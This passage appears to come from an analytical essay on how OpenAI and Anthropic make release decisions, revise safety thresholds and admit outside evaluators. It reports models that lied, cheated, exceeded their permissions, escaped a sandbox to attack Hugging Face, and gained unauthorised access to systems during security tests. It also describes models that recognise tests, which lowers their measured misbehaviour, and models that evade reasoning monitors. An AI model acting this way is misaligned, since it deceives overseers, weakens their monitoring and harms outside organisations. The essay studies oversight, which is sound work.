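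Test scores may also make a newer model look safer than it is. Mowshowitz reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026) that the system card, OpenAI's detailed safety report on the release, found that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested. Suppose a model misbehaves in 2% of tasks it recognises as tests and 10% of all other tasks. If it recognises half of its tests, its measured rate is 6%. If it recognises nine tenths of them, the rate falls to 2.8%, although its behaviour in real work has not changed. An equal score is therefore a somewhat worse result for a model that recognises more of its tests. The system card also found that GPT-6.2 Astra was better in some tests at evading monitors that read its reasoning, so it may also be harder to monitor after release.

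### Scrutiny, stricter standards or a worse model

The simplest explanation for the shelving is that GPT-6.1 Astra was a worse model than those OpenAI released. Gangwar (2026) notes in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* that the company launched GPT-6 Astra in early September and two more models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, in the week before the shelving. By then the public outcry over AI risk had lasted two weeks. If fear of public reaction had been enough to stop a release, OpenAI would have had reason to hold back Sol and Luna as well.

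But a worse model changes the decision only if somebody has a rule or a habit of refusing it. Before May 2025, OpenAI did not treat the results of its deception tests as a direct reason to block a launch. By September 2026, deception was one of the two reasons it gave for blocking one. The sequence suggests that OpenAI kept its earlier promise, though no report directly connects the shelving to that promise.

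OpenAI had also tightened its practices during the summer, before the outcry. Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, reported on 18 August that the company had paused frontier training and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox. OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on models it intended to release, and its largest planned training run remained on hold, according to SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls Model Security With Sandboxing, 30-Minute Alerts, and Training Pauses*. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported that the new monitoring requires about 20% extra computing power, a substantial amount for a company short of computers.

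The public was already watching when those measures were taken, since the Hugging Face attack was known and embarrassing. Public scrutiny can lead a company to write stricter standards, so the two explanations don't really conflict. It can also change how leaders apply a standard. After a summer of misbehaving agents, a company could expect much more blame than in 2025 if it released an agent known to exceed its permissions and an accident followed, and much less blame if it was cautious. As in the earlier model of delay, that shift could lead someone to hold back an AI model they would have released in 2025, even if they thought the risk was the same.

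Scrutiny probably affected the announcement more than the decision. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that OpenAI confirmed the shelving after the *Journal* broke the story. But Jain had given the newspaper an interview, so the company took part in the story. The story appeared a day before AI executives were due to meet President Trump, and on the day it appeared, OpenAI also published its proposal for safety documentation during training. The timing was convenient for appearing careful, but OpenAI may have shelved the model for other reasons, and nobody outside the company knows when it decided to do so.

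OpenAI also had reasons unrelated to safety or reputation. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reports that earlier that month, heavy use of Astra had left the company so short of computing power that it stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan. Another popular model might have made the shortage worse. Customers still had GPT-6 Astra and waited at most two months for an improvement, since GPT-6.2 Astra arrived in November. Because OpenAI gave up little by taking this precaution, it is weak evidence of conviction, as was Anthropic's delay of its next model.

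The kind of evidence available is a better explanation for the different decisions than the downside of delay, which was small in both cases. Delaying the GPT-4o update would have done little harm because users had a good earlier version and did not know that a new one was coming. In 2025 the numbers favoured release and only a few people's impressions counted against it, whereas in 2026 the researchers' concerns and the test results agreed. OpenAI has therefore shown that it will hold back a model that fails tests, but there has not yet been another public case in which one of its models did well on every test and made its experts uneasy.

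OpenAI would probably have delayed GPT-6.1 Astra even with less public anger, given the summer's incidents and its own test results. It is less clear that it would have dropped the model instead of patching it, because in November it accepted extra instructions as a partial remedy for GPT-6.2 Astra's omissions. Either GPT-6.1 Astra's faults were too serious for extra instructions to be enough, or the company was less tolerant in September, when more people were angry. OpenAI could settle this by publishing GPT-6.1 Astra's scores beside those of the models it released before and after.

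### The standard OpenAI states

In *Managing frontier AI risk*, OpenAI acknowledges that stricter requirements are slowing its releases. Its precautions start in research, where the company cuts a model's environment off from the internet. According to the Japanese news report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026), work stops automatically if monitoring detects that the model has reached the internet anyway, and staff can halt a research model's output within 35 seconds of giving the order. When staff start to use a model, OpenAI tests its alignment and monitors its behaviour, and it adds protections against misuse before the model goes to customers.

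Somebody can check a 35-second time limit, and a chief executive under pressure would find it hard to reinterpret. Whether a model communicates honestly enough about its work is a matter of degree, so an audience has more room to influence the answer. The company's written safety framework covers some of these judgments, but people still have to make them.

### What the Safety and Security Committee can do

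In theory, those people do not make the final decision. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends what safeguards a model needs. OpenAI's leadership can approve or reject the recommendation, and the board's Safety and Security Committee oversees these decisions.

In September 2024, OpenAI announced that company leaders would brief the committee on safety evaluations for major releases, and that the committee could join the full board in delaying a launch over safety concerns. OpenAI's agreement with California's attorney general in October 2025 confirmed that the committee could also require safeguards or halt a release.

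OpenAI's account of the GPT-4o update does not mention the committee. The company's leaders considered the update minor, so they may never have brought it to the board. The arrangement apparently missed the sort of decision for which a committee is useful, since management wanted to go ahead and some of its experts had doubts. OpenAI later concluded that there was "no such thing as a 'small' launch". A board could act on this lesson by asking to see every unresolved doubt from expert testers, whatever the size of the release.

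Newspapers said OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra because of concerns that researchers had raised, and Jain, who works for management, explained the decision. OpenAI does not appear to have disclosed whether the committee took part. The committee may not have needed to, because its power to halt a release matters only when management wants to proceed. Outsiders can't tell a committee that never has to use its power from one that is unwilling to use it, so the shelving is no evidence that the committee would stop a release that Altman wanted.

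### Robinson's resignation and the models that stay inside

David Robinson had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports. By early October, he had resigned and called the company's culture "broken", according to Digital Market Reports' *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns...* (2026). OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slowed down when necessary.

OpenAI could point to a model it had just shelved. Robinson knew how the company turned its test results into public reports, as few outsiders do, and so was well placed to notice problems. But a departing employee has an audience too, especially so soon after the uproar over Coxon's resignation, and a strong word like "broken" attracts more attention than a list of specific failures would.

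Both could be right, because a company may reliably stop a model that fails a test while its staff still find it hard to raise a problem that no test measures. The GPT-4o testers were in that position. OpenAI has changed its rules since then, but outsiders would find it difficult to enforce rules about whose doubts count. It would help to know how often testers have objected to a release since May 2025 and what the company did each time.

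Shelving a model also does not by itself reduce the danger of using it inside the company. In November, Axios reported staff concerns about unreleased models, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face had escaped from OpenAI's own tests, not from a product. Ray reports that Jain said OpenAI wanted its models to be safe during internal development as well as after release. Customers and journalists can hold OpenAI to safety after release, as they did within days in April 2025, but they have no similar way to notice if its staff keep using a model that the company considers too deceptive to sell.

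## Written safety thresholds and their revisions under pressure

A safety threshold is a rule that ties a test result to a safeguard or a delay. It is written in advance because it is easier to argue that a model is honest or safe enough once the results are in and people are waiting for the model. Anthropic published the first set of thresholds for frontier AI in September 2023, and OpenAI followed within a few months.

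The argument for written safety thresholds is that people set them before anyone knows whose product they will delay, so an audience has less influence over the decision later. This works only if people who want different answers read the threshold the same way and the test distinguishes dangerous models from harmless ones. It must also be hard for the company to rewrite the threshold once it dislikes the result, and somebody must notice if the company breaks it.

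### From a biology test to a decision

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since 8 July, sets a threshold for chemical and biological weapons. A model crosses it if it could significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use a weapon that could cause catastrophic damage. Staff test what the model knows and can do. If it may have crossed the threshold, Anthropic applies protections called ASL-3, which include classifiers (separate AI systems that block dangerous requests and answers), rewards for outsiders who find ways around the classifiers, and security against theft of the model. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, then decide whether the risk assessment is adequate and whether to go ahead.

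Anthropic's earlier *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) was stricter on that last step. It describes the policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that keep the risk acceptable.

Testing has also become less informative. Anthropic (2026) said when announcing version 3.0 that its models now pass most of the quick biology tests, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low. But passing them does not show that the risk is high. Suppose staff think there is a 20% chance that a model is over the threshold, and every model over the threshold passes. A pass raises that chance to 71% if 10% of models below the threshold also pass, but only to 22% if 90% of them do. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to get better evidence, but the results were ambiguous, and stronger models were available by the time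 such studies finished.

When tests can't show whether a model has crossed a safety threshold, the decision depends on who has the burden of proof. From October 2024, Anthropic required an affirmative case that a model was far enough below each threshold, so doubt counted in favour of safeguards. In May 2025 it activated ASL-3 safeguards for the first time, as a precaution. Anyone who wanted to launch without them would have had to show that the model was far enough below the threshold, which is much harder than casting doubt on a worrying test result.

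This episode is the best evidence that a written threshold can hold when the facts are unclear. However, Anthropic reports that the safeguards came at a reasonable cost, so it is weak evidence of what the company would do if a threshold required it to hold back a model for a year.

### Nine versions of Anthropic's policy

Anthropic published nine versions of the policy in less than three years, five of them in 2026. The table lists the main changes, based on the company's change log.

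| Version | Tightened or added | Loosened or dropped | Anthropic's reason for loosening |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0, October 2024 | Threshold for AI that greatly advances AI research; affirmative case that models are below thresholds | Full assessments every six months instead of three; ability to replicate autonomously no longer triggers stricter safeguards automatically | Frequent tests crowded out better ones; the ability was less dangerous than first thought |
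| 2.1, March 2025 | Threshold for helping state weapons programmes | Promise to define tests for the next safety level before reaching it | Dangerous abilities do not arrive in neat levels |
| 2.2, May 2025 | None | ASL-3 security against sophisticated insiders | Few employees could steal a model, and misuse by many users was the main danger |
| 3.0, February 2026 | Regular risk reports, published safety goals, outside review in some cases | Promise to hold back models whatever rivals do | One company cannot meet the highest standards alone |
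| 3.4, July 2026 | Disclosure of every redaction in a risk report | Fewer staff see fully unredacted reports; narrower threshold for automated research | Some information is too sensitive to share widely; the old wording could count steady progress as a dramatic acceleration |

Versions 3.1 to 3.3 mostly clarified definitions. They also gave new powers over outside review to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of trustees who help choose Anthropic's directors.

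Most of the reasons for the revisions are plausible. The change on insiders makes sense if the danger comes from thousands of users tricking the model rather than one employee stealing it. But Anthropic relaxed its security standard in the same month it first had to meet it. A company would do this if it had learned something about the threat, but also if it had found that it was going to miss the deadline.

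Version 3.0 was the largest change. Anthropic argued that if one developer paused while others carried on, the least careful companies would set the pace. It also pointed to ambiguous tests, an "anti-regulatory political climate", and safeguards that no company could build alone. It cited a report by the research organisation RAND, which found that security against the most capable state attackers was "currently not possible". Anthropic therefore separated what it plans to do itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and it doesn't promise to carry out the industry-wide measures on its own.

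The company changed what it was willing to promise partly because governments had lost interest in safety, not because AI had become less dangerous.

Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, objects that the rewrite broke promises many people had relied on when making important decisions. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, from the AI governance research centre GovAI, is milder. It prefers honesty about constraints to commitments that a company won't follow, but warns that other companies may use the change as an excuse to weaken theirs. Anthropic similarly argues in its own defence that it could have defined the next level of safeguards so loosely that compliance was easy, but chose to admit the problem instead.

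Open revision is better than quiet reinterpretation because outsiders can at least see it and object. But Mowshowitz's complaint still holds, because if a promise lasts only until it becomes hard to keep, the people who relied on it got less than they thought.

### OpenAI's clause about careless rivals

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework originally rated models from low to critical risk, and the company would not release one rated above "medium". Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI dropped this limit in an April 2025 revision. The company would now release a "high risk" model if it had taken appropriate steps to reduce the danger. It would also consider releasing a "critical risk" model if a rival had already released a similar one.

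OpenAI presented the revision as a simplification, with two capability levels that each carry specific requirements. A model with High capability could make existing routes to severe harm easier, and one with Critical capability could create new routes. According to The Decoder, High systems need safeguards before release, and Critical systems also need them during development. OpenAI also moved political persuasion out of the framework and into its ordinary usage rules.

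The most disputed change was a clause allowing OpenAI to adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risk had changed and announce the adjustment publicly. It also promised to keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's.

A reasonable argument for the clause is that strict filters on OpenAI's model prevent less harm if a rival's unguarded model already helps people build weapons. But the clause also means that a more careful company can loosen its rules because of what the least careful company does. A third company with a similar clause can then cite both companies to justify loosening its own rules.

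Anthropic's version 3.4 treats rivals differently, although the result may be similar. If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a highly capable model, it promises to delay its own until it can make a strong argument that the model is safe. If it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models are careful, it promises to match their precautions. Neither promise applies if a single careless rival is close behind. Anthropic could still delay, and would have to explain its reasoning and get the approval of its board and trustees if it relied heavily on the comparison with rivals.

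Both clauses therefore require judgments about other companies, whose models and safeguards outsiders can only partly see. A leader who wants to launch can conclude that a rival is close behind or careless.

*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a post on the 2025 revision, argues that the framework isn't much of a commitment because OpenAI had not specified how sure it must be that safeguards work or yet worked out what to do about Critical models. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, adds that the framework covers only threats that somebody has already named and can measure.

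The gap over Critical models mattered sixteen months later. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out Critical hacking ability in its coming model Astra, a conclusion it had reached only the night before. By 18 August the company was rewriting the framework, as Constantin reported. On 1 September, OpenAI confirmed in *Path to Astra* that Astra was its first Critical model, able to find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance. It began selling the model that month.

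OpenAI deserves some credit for reporting the worrying results within a day when it could have waited for clearer ones, especially as the Hugging Face attack had already embarrassed it. A "Critical" rating also advertises a model's power, though, so the announcement was less damaging than it looks. OpenAI kept the label under pressure, but it had not settled in advance everything the label would require, and was still doing so when it had a Critical model that customers wanted. It does not appear to have published a finished replacement for the framework since.

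### A threshold that nobody could read off a graph

Anthropic had the same difficulty with its threshold for automated research. One way to cross it is for AI to double the pace of AI progress. In the policy's example, computing power and algorithmic efficiency would each normally triple in a year, for a combined ninefold gain. Doubling the pace would fit two such years into one, for an 81-fold gain (9 × 9).

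The company must also find it plausible that automation accounts for much of the doubling, and think the trend will probably lead to even greater acceleration. It compares the current pace with the fastest it has seen over an extended period without much help from AI, and with the pace it would expect now without that help.

Anthropic narrowed this threshold on 8 July 2026 by clarifying that a constant or slowing pace would not count, even if progress would have been far slower without AI. The stated reason is sensible, since the threshold is meant to detect AI development that feeds on itself, and Anthropic admits that this "has proven difficult to operationalize". But the timing is awkward, because the company's next risk report assessed its models as of 15 July, one week later, and found an acceleration of less than a factor of 2.

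The public could not easily tell how much less. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that METR, which saw the private version, calculated a factor of 1.97 from Anthropic's figures. In the policy's example, that would be a gain of about 76 instead of 81. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold. According to Zinner, most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking they had not.

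The difference between 1.97 and 2 is far smaller than the likely measurement error. A precise threshold gives little protection against pressure when a result falls this close to it, because anyone who prefers one answer can find a defensible assumption that produces it. A clear default would help more, such as treating any estimate above 1.7 as a crossing unless the company can show otherwise.

Anthropic eventually declared the threshold met in the prospectus for its upcoming public share sale. Zinner compared successive versions of the document. On 2 November the company wrote that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, and on 10 November it wrote that it had done so. It based this conclusion on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, rather than on what it had observed in current ones. Zinner found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its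 policy page.

The declaration is evidence against the suspicion that Anthropic narrowed the threshold in July to avoid ever crossing it, because a company set on denial would be unlikely to have volunteered a forecast four months later. But the audience now included investors, who can sue over a misleading prospectus and may also like to hear that AI is speeding up a company's research. Anthropic therefore had little reason to stay quiet, whether it was worried about lawsuits or hoping to impress investors.

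The declaration did not automatically stop anything. The current policy calls for ambitious security research, detailed records of AI development that other AI systems check for threats, and outside review of risk reports whose redactions hide important information. In the filing, Anthropic wrote that it was still "evaluating the implications". The pretraining delay came 20 days later, but outsiders can't tell whether the threshold influenced it.

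### The 14-day wait

Anthropic's newest rule sets a waiting period that doesn't depend on any measurement. On 30 November 2026, the company said it would wait 14 days before using its most advanced models to improve future ones (BNN Bloomberg, *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI*, 2026). The wait could grow over time, according to The Straits Times (*Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI*, 2026). Amodei wants Congress to require a longer wait of 60 to 90 days, according to Parekh (*AI*, 2026).

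The wait gives staff time to study a model before it influences its successor. A fixed wait also slows development proportionally more when development is faster, without anyone having to decide whether progress has doubled. If each model takes 120 days to produce the next and no development happens during the wait, a 14-day wait adds 12% to the cycle, while 60 to 90 days would add 50% to 75%. If AI speeds up research and the cycle falls to 30 days, the same 14 days add 47%. These figures are upper limits, because researchers can go on using the previous model during the wait.

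A date is also hard to reinterpret, but it is easier to dispute what counts as a new frontier model, or whether a project is safety or capabilities research, since the same experiment can be both. The larger weakness is that Anthropic calls the wait an experiment and can end it at any time. Parekh reports that the company's shares rose about 8% in early trading on the day of the announcement, so investors did not seem to expect the rule to cost much. A legally required wait would be stronger because it would also bind rivals, removing the main excuse for abandoning it.

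In a plan dated 19 October, Anthropic promised another policy, this one on the pace of development, by 15 January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026). The company expects to begin pretraining its next model that month. It would be better to publish the policy before training starts, while it can still constrain that training.

### What it costs to rewrite a promise

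Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes to its policy, and the board approves them after consulting the trustees. The officer also settles questions of interpretation. The company must publish a new version by the day it takes effect, so it doesn't have to give advance notice. These steps prevent a single executive from changing the policy alone, but largely the same people write, apply and revise it.

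In its review of the policy's first year, Anthropic reported four lapses, all of which it thought posed minimal risk. In one, it had finished a round of tests three days late, and it responded by extending the interval from three months to six so that staff would not have to rush. In three of the four cases, the remedy included changing the policy's text. Each change is defensible, and few companies would have admitted to being three days late. But a company that can respond to a breach by changing its own rules could easily excuse a more serious breach the same way.

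A public promise may bind a company, but the defensive bolstering seen in laboratory experiments could also lead the company to stretch the promise's meaning to avoid admitting that it broke it. Anthropic's record is mixed. Its policy led it to build better safeguards, which it activated before it was sure the policy required them. It kept the promise while the burden was moderate, then withdrew it before the burden became very high.

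Less binding promises can also get results. Since February 2026, Anthropic has published safety goals that it grades itself on but does not treat as firm commitments. *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that the company finished one goal on 6 October, almost three months early. The goal was to develop an internal method at least as good at finding holes in its filters as the hundreds of outsiders in its rewards programme. The company had been only moderately confident of reaching this goal, so it hadn't chosen an easy one, but the goal didn't conflict with selling anything. Goals like this help get useful work done, but they probably wouldn't do much to stop a launch.

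The simplest way to discourage a company from loosening its safety thresholds under pressure would be to delay when the looser thresholds take effect. A stricter rule could apply at once, and a looser one only to models the company has not yet begun to train. Leaders could still correct a bad rule, but they could not loosen it so that a current model passes.

### What California's SB 53 adds

California passed SB 53 in September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. Its main duties apply to developers that train the largest models and have annual revenue above $500 million. Each must write, publish and follow a framework explaining how it assesses catastrophic risks, what thresholds it uses and how it responds when a model crosses one. A developer that makes an important change to its framework must publish the new version and the reasons for the change within 30 days. It must not make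 materially false or misleading statements about its catastrophic risks or its compliance, or retaliate against employees who report serious dangers. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for each violation.

Before SB 53, a company that ignored its own framework risked mainly embarrassment. Now it may also be breaking the law, which gives an official with legal powers a reason to investigate. Staff who notice a breach also have a way to report it. Anthropic already lets employees report possible breaches anonymously and shows unredacted risk reports to at least 200 of them, so some employees would probably know about a serious breach there. Outside evaluators can also check compliance.

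California's law does much less to make thresholds clear or to stop companies from rewriting them. It does not set thresholds or specify tests, and a company may loosen its framework as long as it publishes its reasons. The law also gives companies a new reason to be vague, because it is easier to prove in court that a precise promise was broken. If one company promises to delay any model that scores above 60 on a hacking test and another promises to "consider appropriate measures", the first has the better policy, but it is also the only one likely to be found in breach.

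Anthropic describes its Responsible Scaling Policy as voluntary and handles legal requirements in separate documents, including its Frontier Compliance Framework. The commitments people argue about may therefore not be the ones the state can enforce. A regulator or journalist who wants to know what Anthropic has bound itself to do should compare the policy with those documents.

The fine is also small, since a company with annual revenue of $50 billion takes in $1 million about every ten minutes. The threat of an investigation, with documents and testimony, is a better reason to comply, particularly for a company with public shareholders. Even so, SB 53 will best protect risk judgments at companies that have already written a demanding rule, and it gives other companies little reason to write one.

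## Outside evaluators inside AI companies

A written threshold protects a risk judgment only if someone can check whether the company followed it, and most of the evidence is inside the company. Anthropic publishes risk reports on its models, but Amodei acknowledges that the company chooses what they include and omit. He proposes embedded evaluators, outside assessors with continuing access inside an AI company. Anthropic committed to this in the September essay that called for slower development, and Altman promised the same for OpenAI that day.

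Embedded evaluators don't sell models, so they have less reason than the company's leaders to judge a model safe. But the company decides which evaluators to admit, what they may see and how much of it they may publish, so it can still influence their findings.

### What readers of a risk report can check

Anthropic argues in its *Risk Report* (August 2026) that its models are unlikely to be able to do serious harm covertly, and that its staff are very unlikely to have missed severe misalignment throughout a model's behaviour. It also thinks its safeguards would probably limit most of the harm from misaligned models.

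Readers can check whether these conclusions follow from the evidence presented and whether the company's ratings have changed. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post for cybersecurity professionals, notes that Anthropic raised its rating for misalignment from "very low" to "low". The company also disclosed that it had overlooked an eleven-month gap in a safety classifier. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, discusses other admissions, including that Anthropic trained a production model directly on misaligned behaviour and let unmonitored agents reach sensitive resources.

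These are embarrassing to publish, so Anthropic evidently doesn't omit everything that looks bad. But a company that admits modest failures can still leave out a worse one, and readers couldn't tell from the 186-page report.

Preparing for outside review can also help a company find problems it has missed. In July, Anthropic disclosed three incidents, found by searching about 141,000 transcripts, in which its models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security tests. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that in August, staff gathering transcripts to share with METR noticed a set the search had missed, which contained a fourth incident. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no others as severe. A thorough internal audit might also have found the fourth incident, but Anthropic had already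 published its findings when METR's interest led it to look again.

### METR's October review

In October, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) gave METR's opinion of Anthropic's case. The reviewers read the internal version of the report, including examples Anthropic had withheld from the public, but they relied on no other evidence and called their review "relatively lightweight".

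The outside evaluators' best guess was that Anthropic was right that the risk of catastrophe from misalignment in its July models was low. They thought so mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. That reason gets weaker as models become more capable, so the evaluators' agreement provides little reassurance about the next model.

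Jurkovic and colleagues called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. If the methods would miss it, a "low" rating is weak evidence of safety, just as good user ratings were weak evidence that the flattering version of GPT-4o was safe.

The withheld examples led the reviewers to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic may have had a good reason to withhold them, since examples of what a monitor misses could help someone evade it. But the public version still gave readers too favourable an impression.

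METR (2026) had reached a similar verdict in the spring, when it reviewed Anthropic's claim that Claude Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research. Anthropic had relied partly on a staff survey, in which it counted one missing answer as a "no". METR thought the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk. It wrote that it would probably have rejected Anthropic's conclusion on the report's evidence alone, but accepted it because of later evidence, including METR's own tests of the model.

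In four reviews between October 2025 and November 2026, METR criticised parts of Anthropic's reasoning but agreed each time that the catastrophic risk was low. We would expect this if the risk was low and the arguments were weak, or if evaluators felt free to criticise a company's reasoning but hesitated to reject its conclusion. METR said in November that Anthropic's July models had plausibly crossed the threshold for automated research, which counts somewhat against the second explanation, but it has not yet had to tell Anthropic that a model is too dangerous to use.

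Outsiders don't see much of an evaluator's influence, because companies correct mistakes before anyone else sees them. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) lists three significant and nine minor problems, while an earlier draft listed six significant and 17 minor ones. Anthropic had fixed many of them between drafts. These fixes improved Anthropic's report but also made its first attempt look better than it was. METR reduced this problem by publishing the earlier totals, and in the spring it published both its original review and an updated one.

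### The terms of access

Anthropic used to have more control over what METR could publish. When METR (2026) evaluated Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release, Anthropic could edit METR's summary, although METR signed off on the final text. Anthropic could also have vetoed the October review, but it neither vetoed nor redacted it.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team was starting to receive employee-like access. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), the team's six members work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic cannot veto what they publish. Anthropic's other evaluators, including the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture, get less access and narrower rights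 to publish.

OpenAI's four assessors work under separate agreements. Two of them have described their terms in some detail, Apollo Research in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Period | Ongoing | Four months | Six weeks |
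| Access | Similar to an employee's | Selected models, training data and monitoring records; approved employees | A handful of models; selected tests and transcripts |
| Publication | Anthropic has no veto | Two reports | No results about models that OpenAI uses only internally |
| Redactions | Anthropic can require narrow ones | OpenAI can request them for confidential information, but not because a finding is unfavourable | OpenAI can request them for intellectual property and other non-public information |

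OpenAI's terms fall short of what Altman promised, and Transluce writes that its access is not comparable to an employee's. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, as saying that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. If an employee who is not on the approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with that employee. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of work, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

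The restriction on conversations may do more damage than the missing messages. A junior researcher who thinks a risk estimate is too low has little reason to approach an evaluator if management will hear about it first. According to *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Apollo also can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. But Apollo can say when OpenAI refuses to confirm something, which gives the company a reason not to refuse too often.

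Transluce's agreement prevents the public from learning about the models the public knows least about. The agents that attacked Hugging Face escaped from internal tests, and Transluce's most important finding could be about a similar model. However, OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee will receive the unredacted findings and can halt a release, so such a finding could still affect a decision even if the public never learns of it.

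OpenAI can also ask assessors to delay publication. Its principles for outside assessment include time to fix problems before they become public (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). Delaying publication makes sense for a security hole that an attacker could use, but less sense for a finding that a company's safety argument is weak, because customers might be using the model before they can read the finding.

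Money is less of a problem. Transluce accepts no payment from OpenAI beyond the cost of computing, equipment and workspace, and METR also evaluated Mythos 5.1 without pay. Anthropic says that evaluators should not own its shares or depend on it financially. Goodfire's position is less clear, because it works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz thinks this work looks much like contract work, and cites a press report that Goodfire turned down OpenAI's offer to buy it for over $5 billion.

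OpenAI's pilots end on their own, so the company would not have to dismiss an evaluator it disliked. Transluce hopes to begin a more complete assessment in early 2027, but the two sides have not settled the details, so its staff will be judging OpenAI's work while they wait to hear how much access they will get next. Transluce can appeal to the Safety and Security Committee about access and redactions, and it will publish which of its requests OpenAI declined. Anthropic can revoke any authority it has given METR, an objection that *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) raised before the October announcement. METR's main protection is the bad publicity Anthropic would get for expelling it, and that protection will shrink if the public loses interest.

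Wider access has also made METR's work harder for others to check. METR saw extensive private data for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic could redact anything not already public. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that publishing it could help other AI developers move faster. METR could still share its main conclusions about risk and say which ones depended on the redacted evidence. But much of that evidence was open to several interpretations, so readers have to trust METR's judgment as well as its honesty.

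### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The best experimental evidence on whether it matters who chooses and pays an auditor comes from factories in Gujarat, India. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the state's environmental regulator on *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). The state required heavily polluting factories to have regular audits, but each factory chose and paid its own auditor.

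The researchers randomly assigned 233 of 473 factories to a new system for two years and left the other 240 under the old one. Under the new system, they assigned auditors to factories at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central pool. Technicians revisited some factories to repeat the auditors' measurements. In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particles in their smoke, when 59% actually did. Many of the false readings were just below the limit.

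Auditors in the new system were 80% less likely to falsely report that a reading met the standard. In response, the factories cut pollution by about 0.2 standard deviations on average, and the dirtiest ones made the largest cuts. Some auditors worked under both systems at the same time and were more honest under the new one, so the improvement came from their incentives rather than from choosing better auditors. But the researchers introduced most of the changes together, so it is hard to say how much each contributed.

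AI companies have adopted only part of this. Like the factories under the old system, they choose their own evaluators, and OpenAI also approves the individual members of Transluce's team. Evaluators such as METR and Transluce don't depend on fees from the companies, so they lack the Gujarat auditors' most obvious motive to lie. But evaluators need access, and a company that can withdraw it has some of a paying client's power. No one routinely repeats a random sample of the evaluators' work. No one pays them for accuracy either, which would be difficult because nobody can score an estimate of catastrophic risk.

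The comparison with factory auditors in Gujarat is imperfect. An auditor who writes down a false number knows it is false, while an AI evaluator mostly judges arguments, where bias can be unconscious. METR has also published criticism of its hosts, while the Gujarat auditors rarely did anything similar until their incentives changed.

Assigning evaluators at random would still be worth trying. Companies could agree on a pool of qualified evaluators and let a third party choose from it at random. A company could object to a person on security grounds but could not choose its own evaluator. A different evaluator could then repeat a randomly chosen part of each assessment. Few organisations are qualified, but even a random choice among four would make it harder for a company to reward a lenient evaluator with more work.

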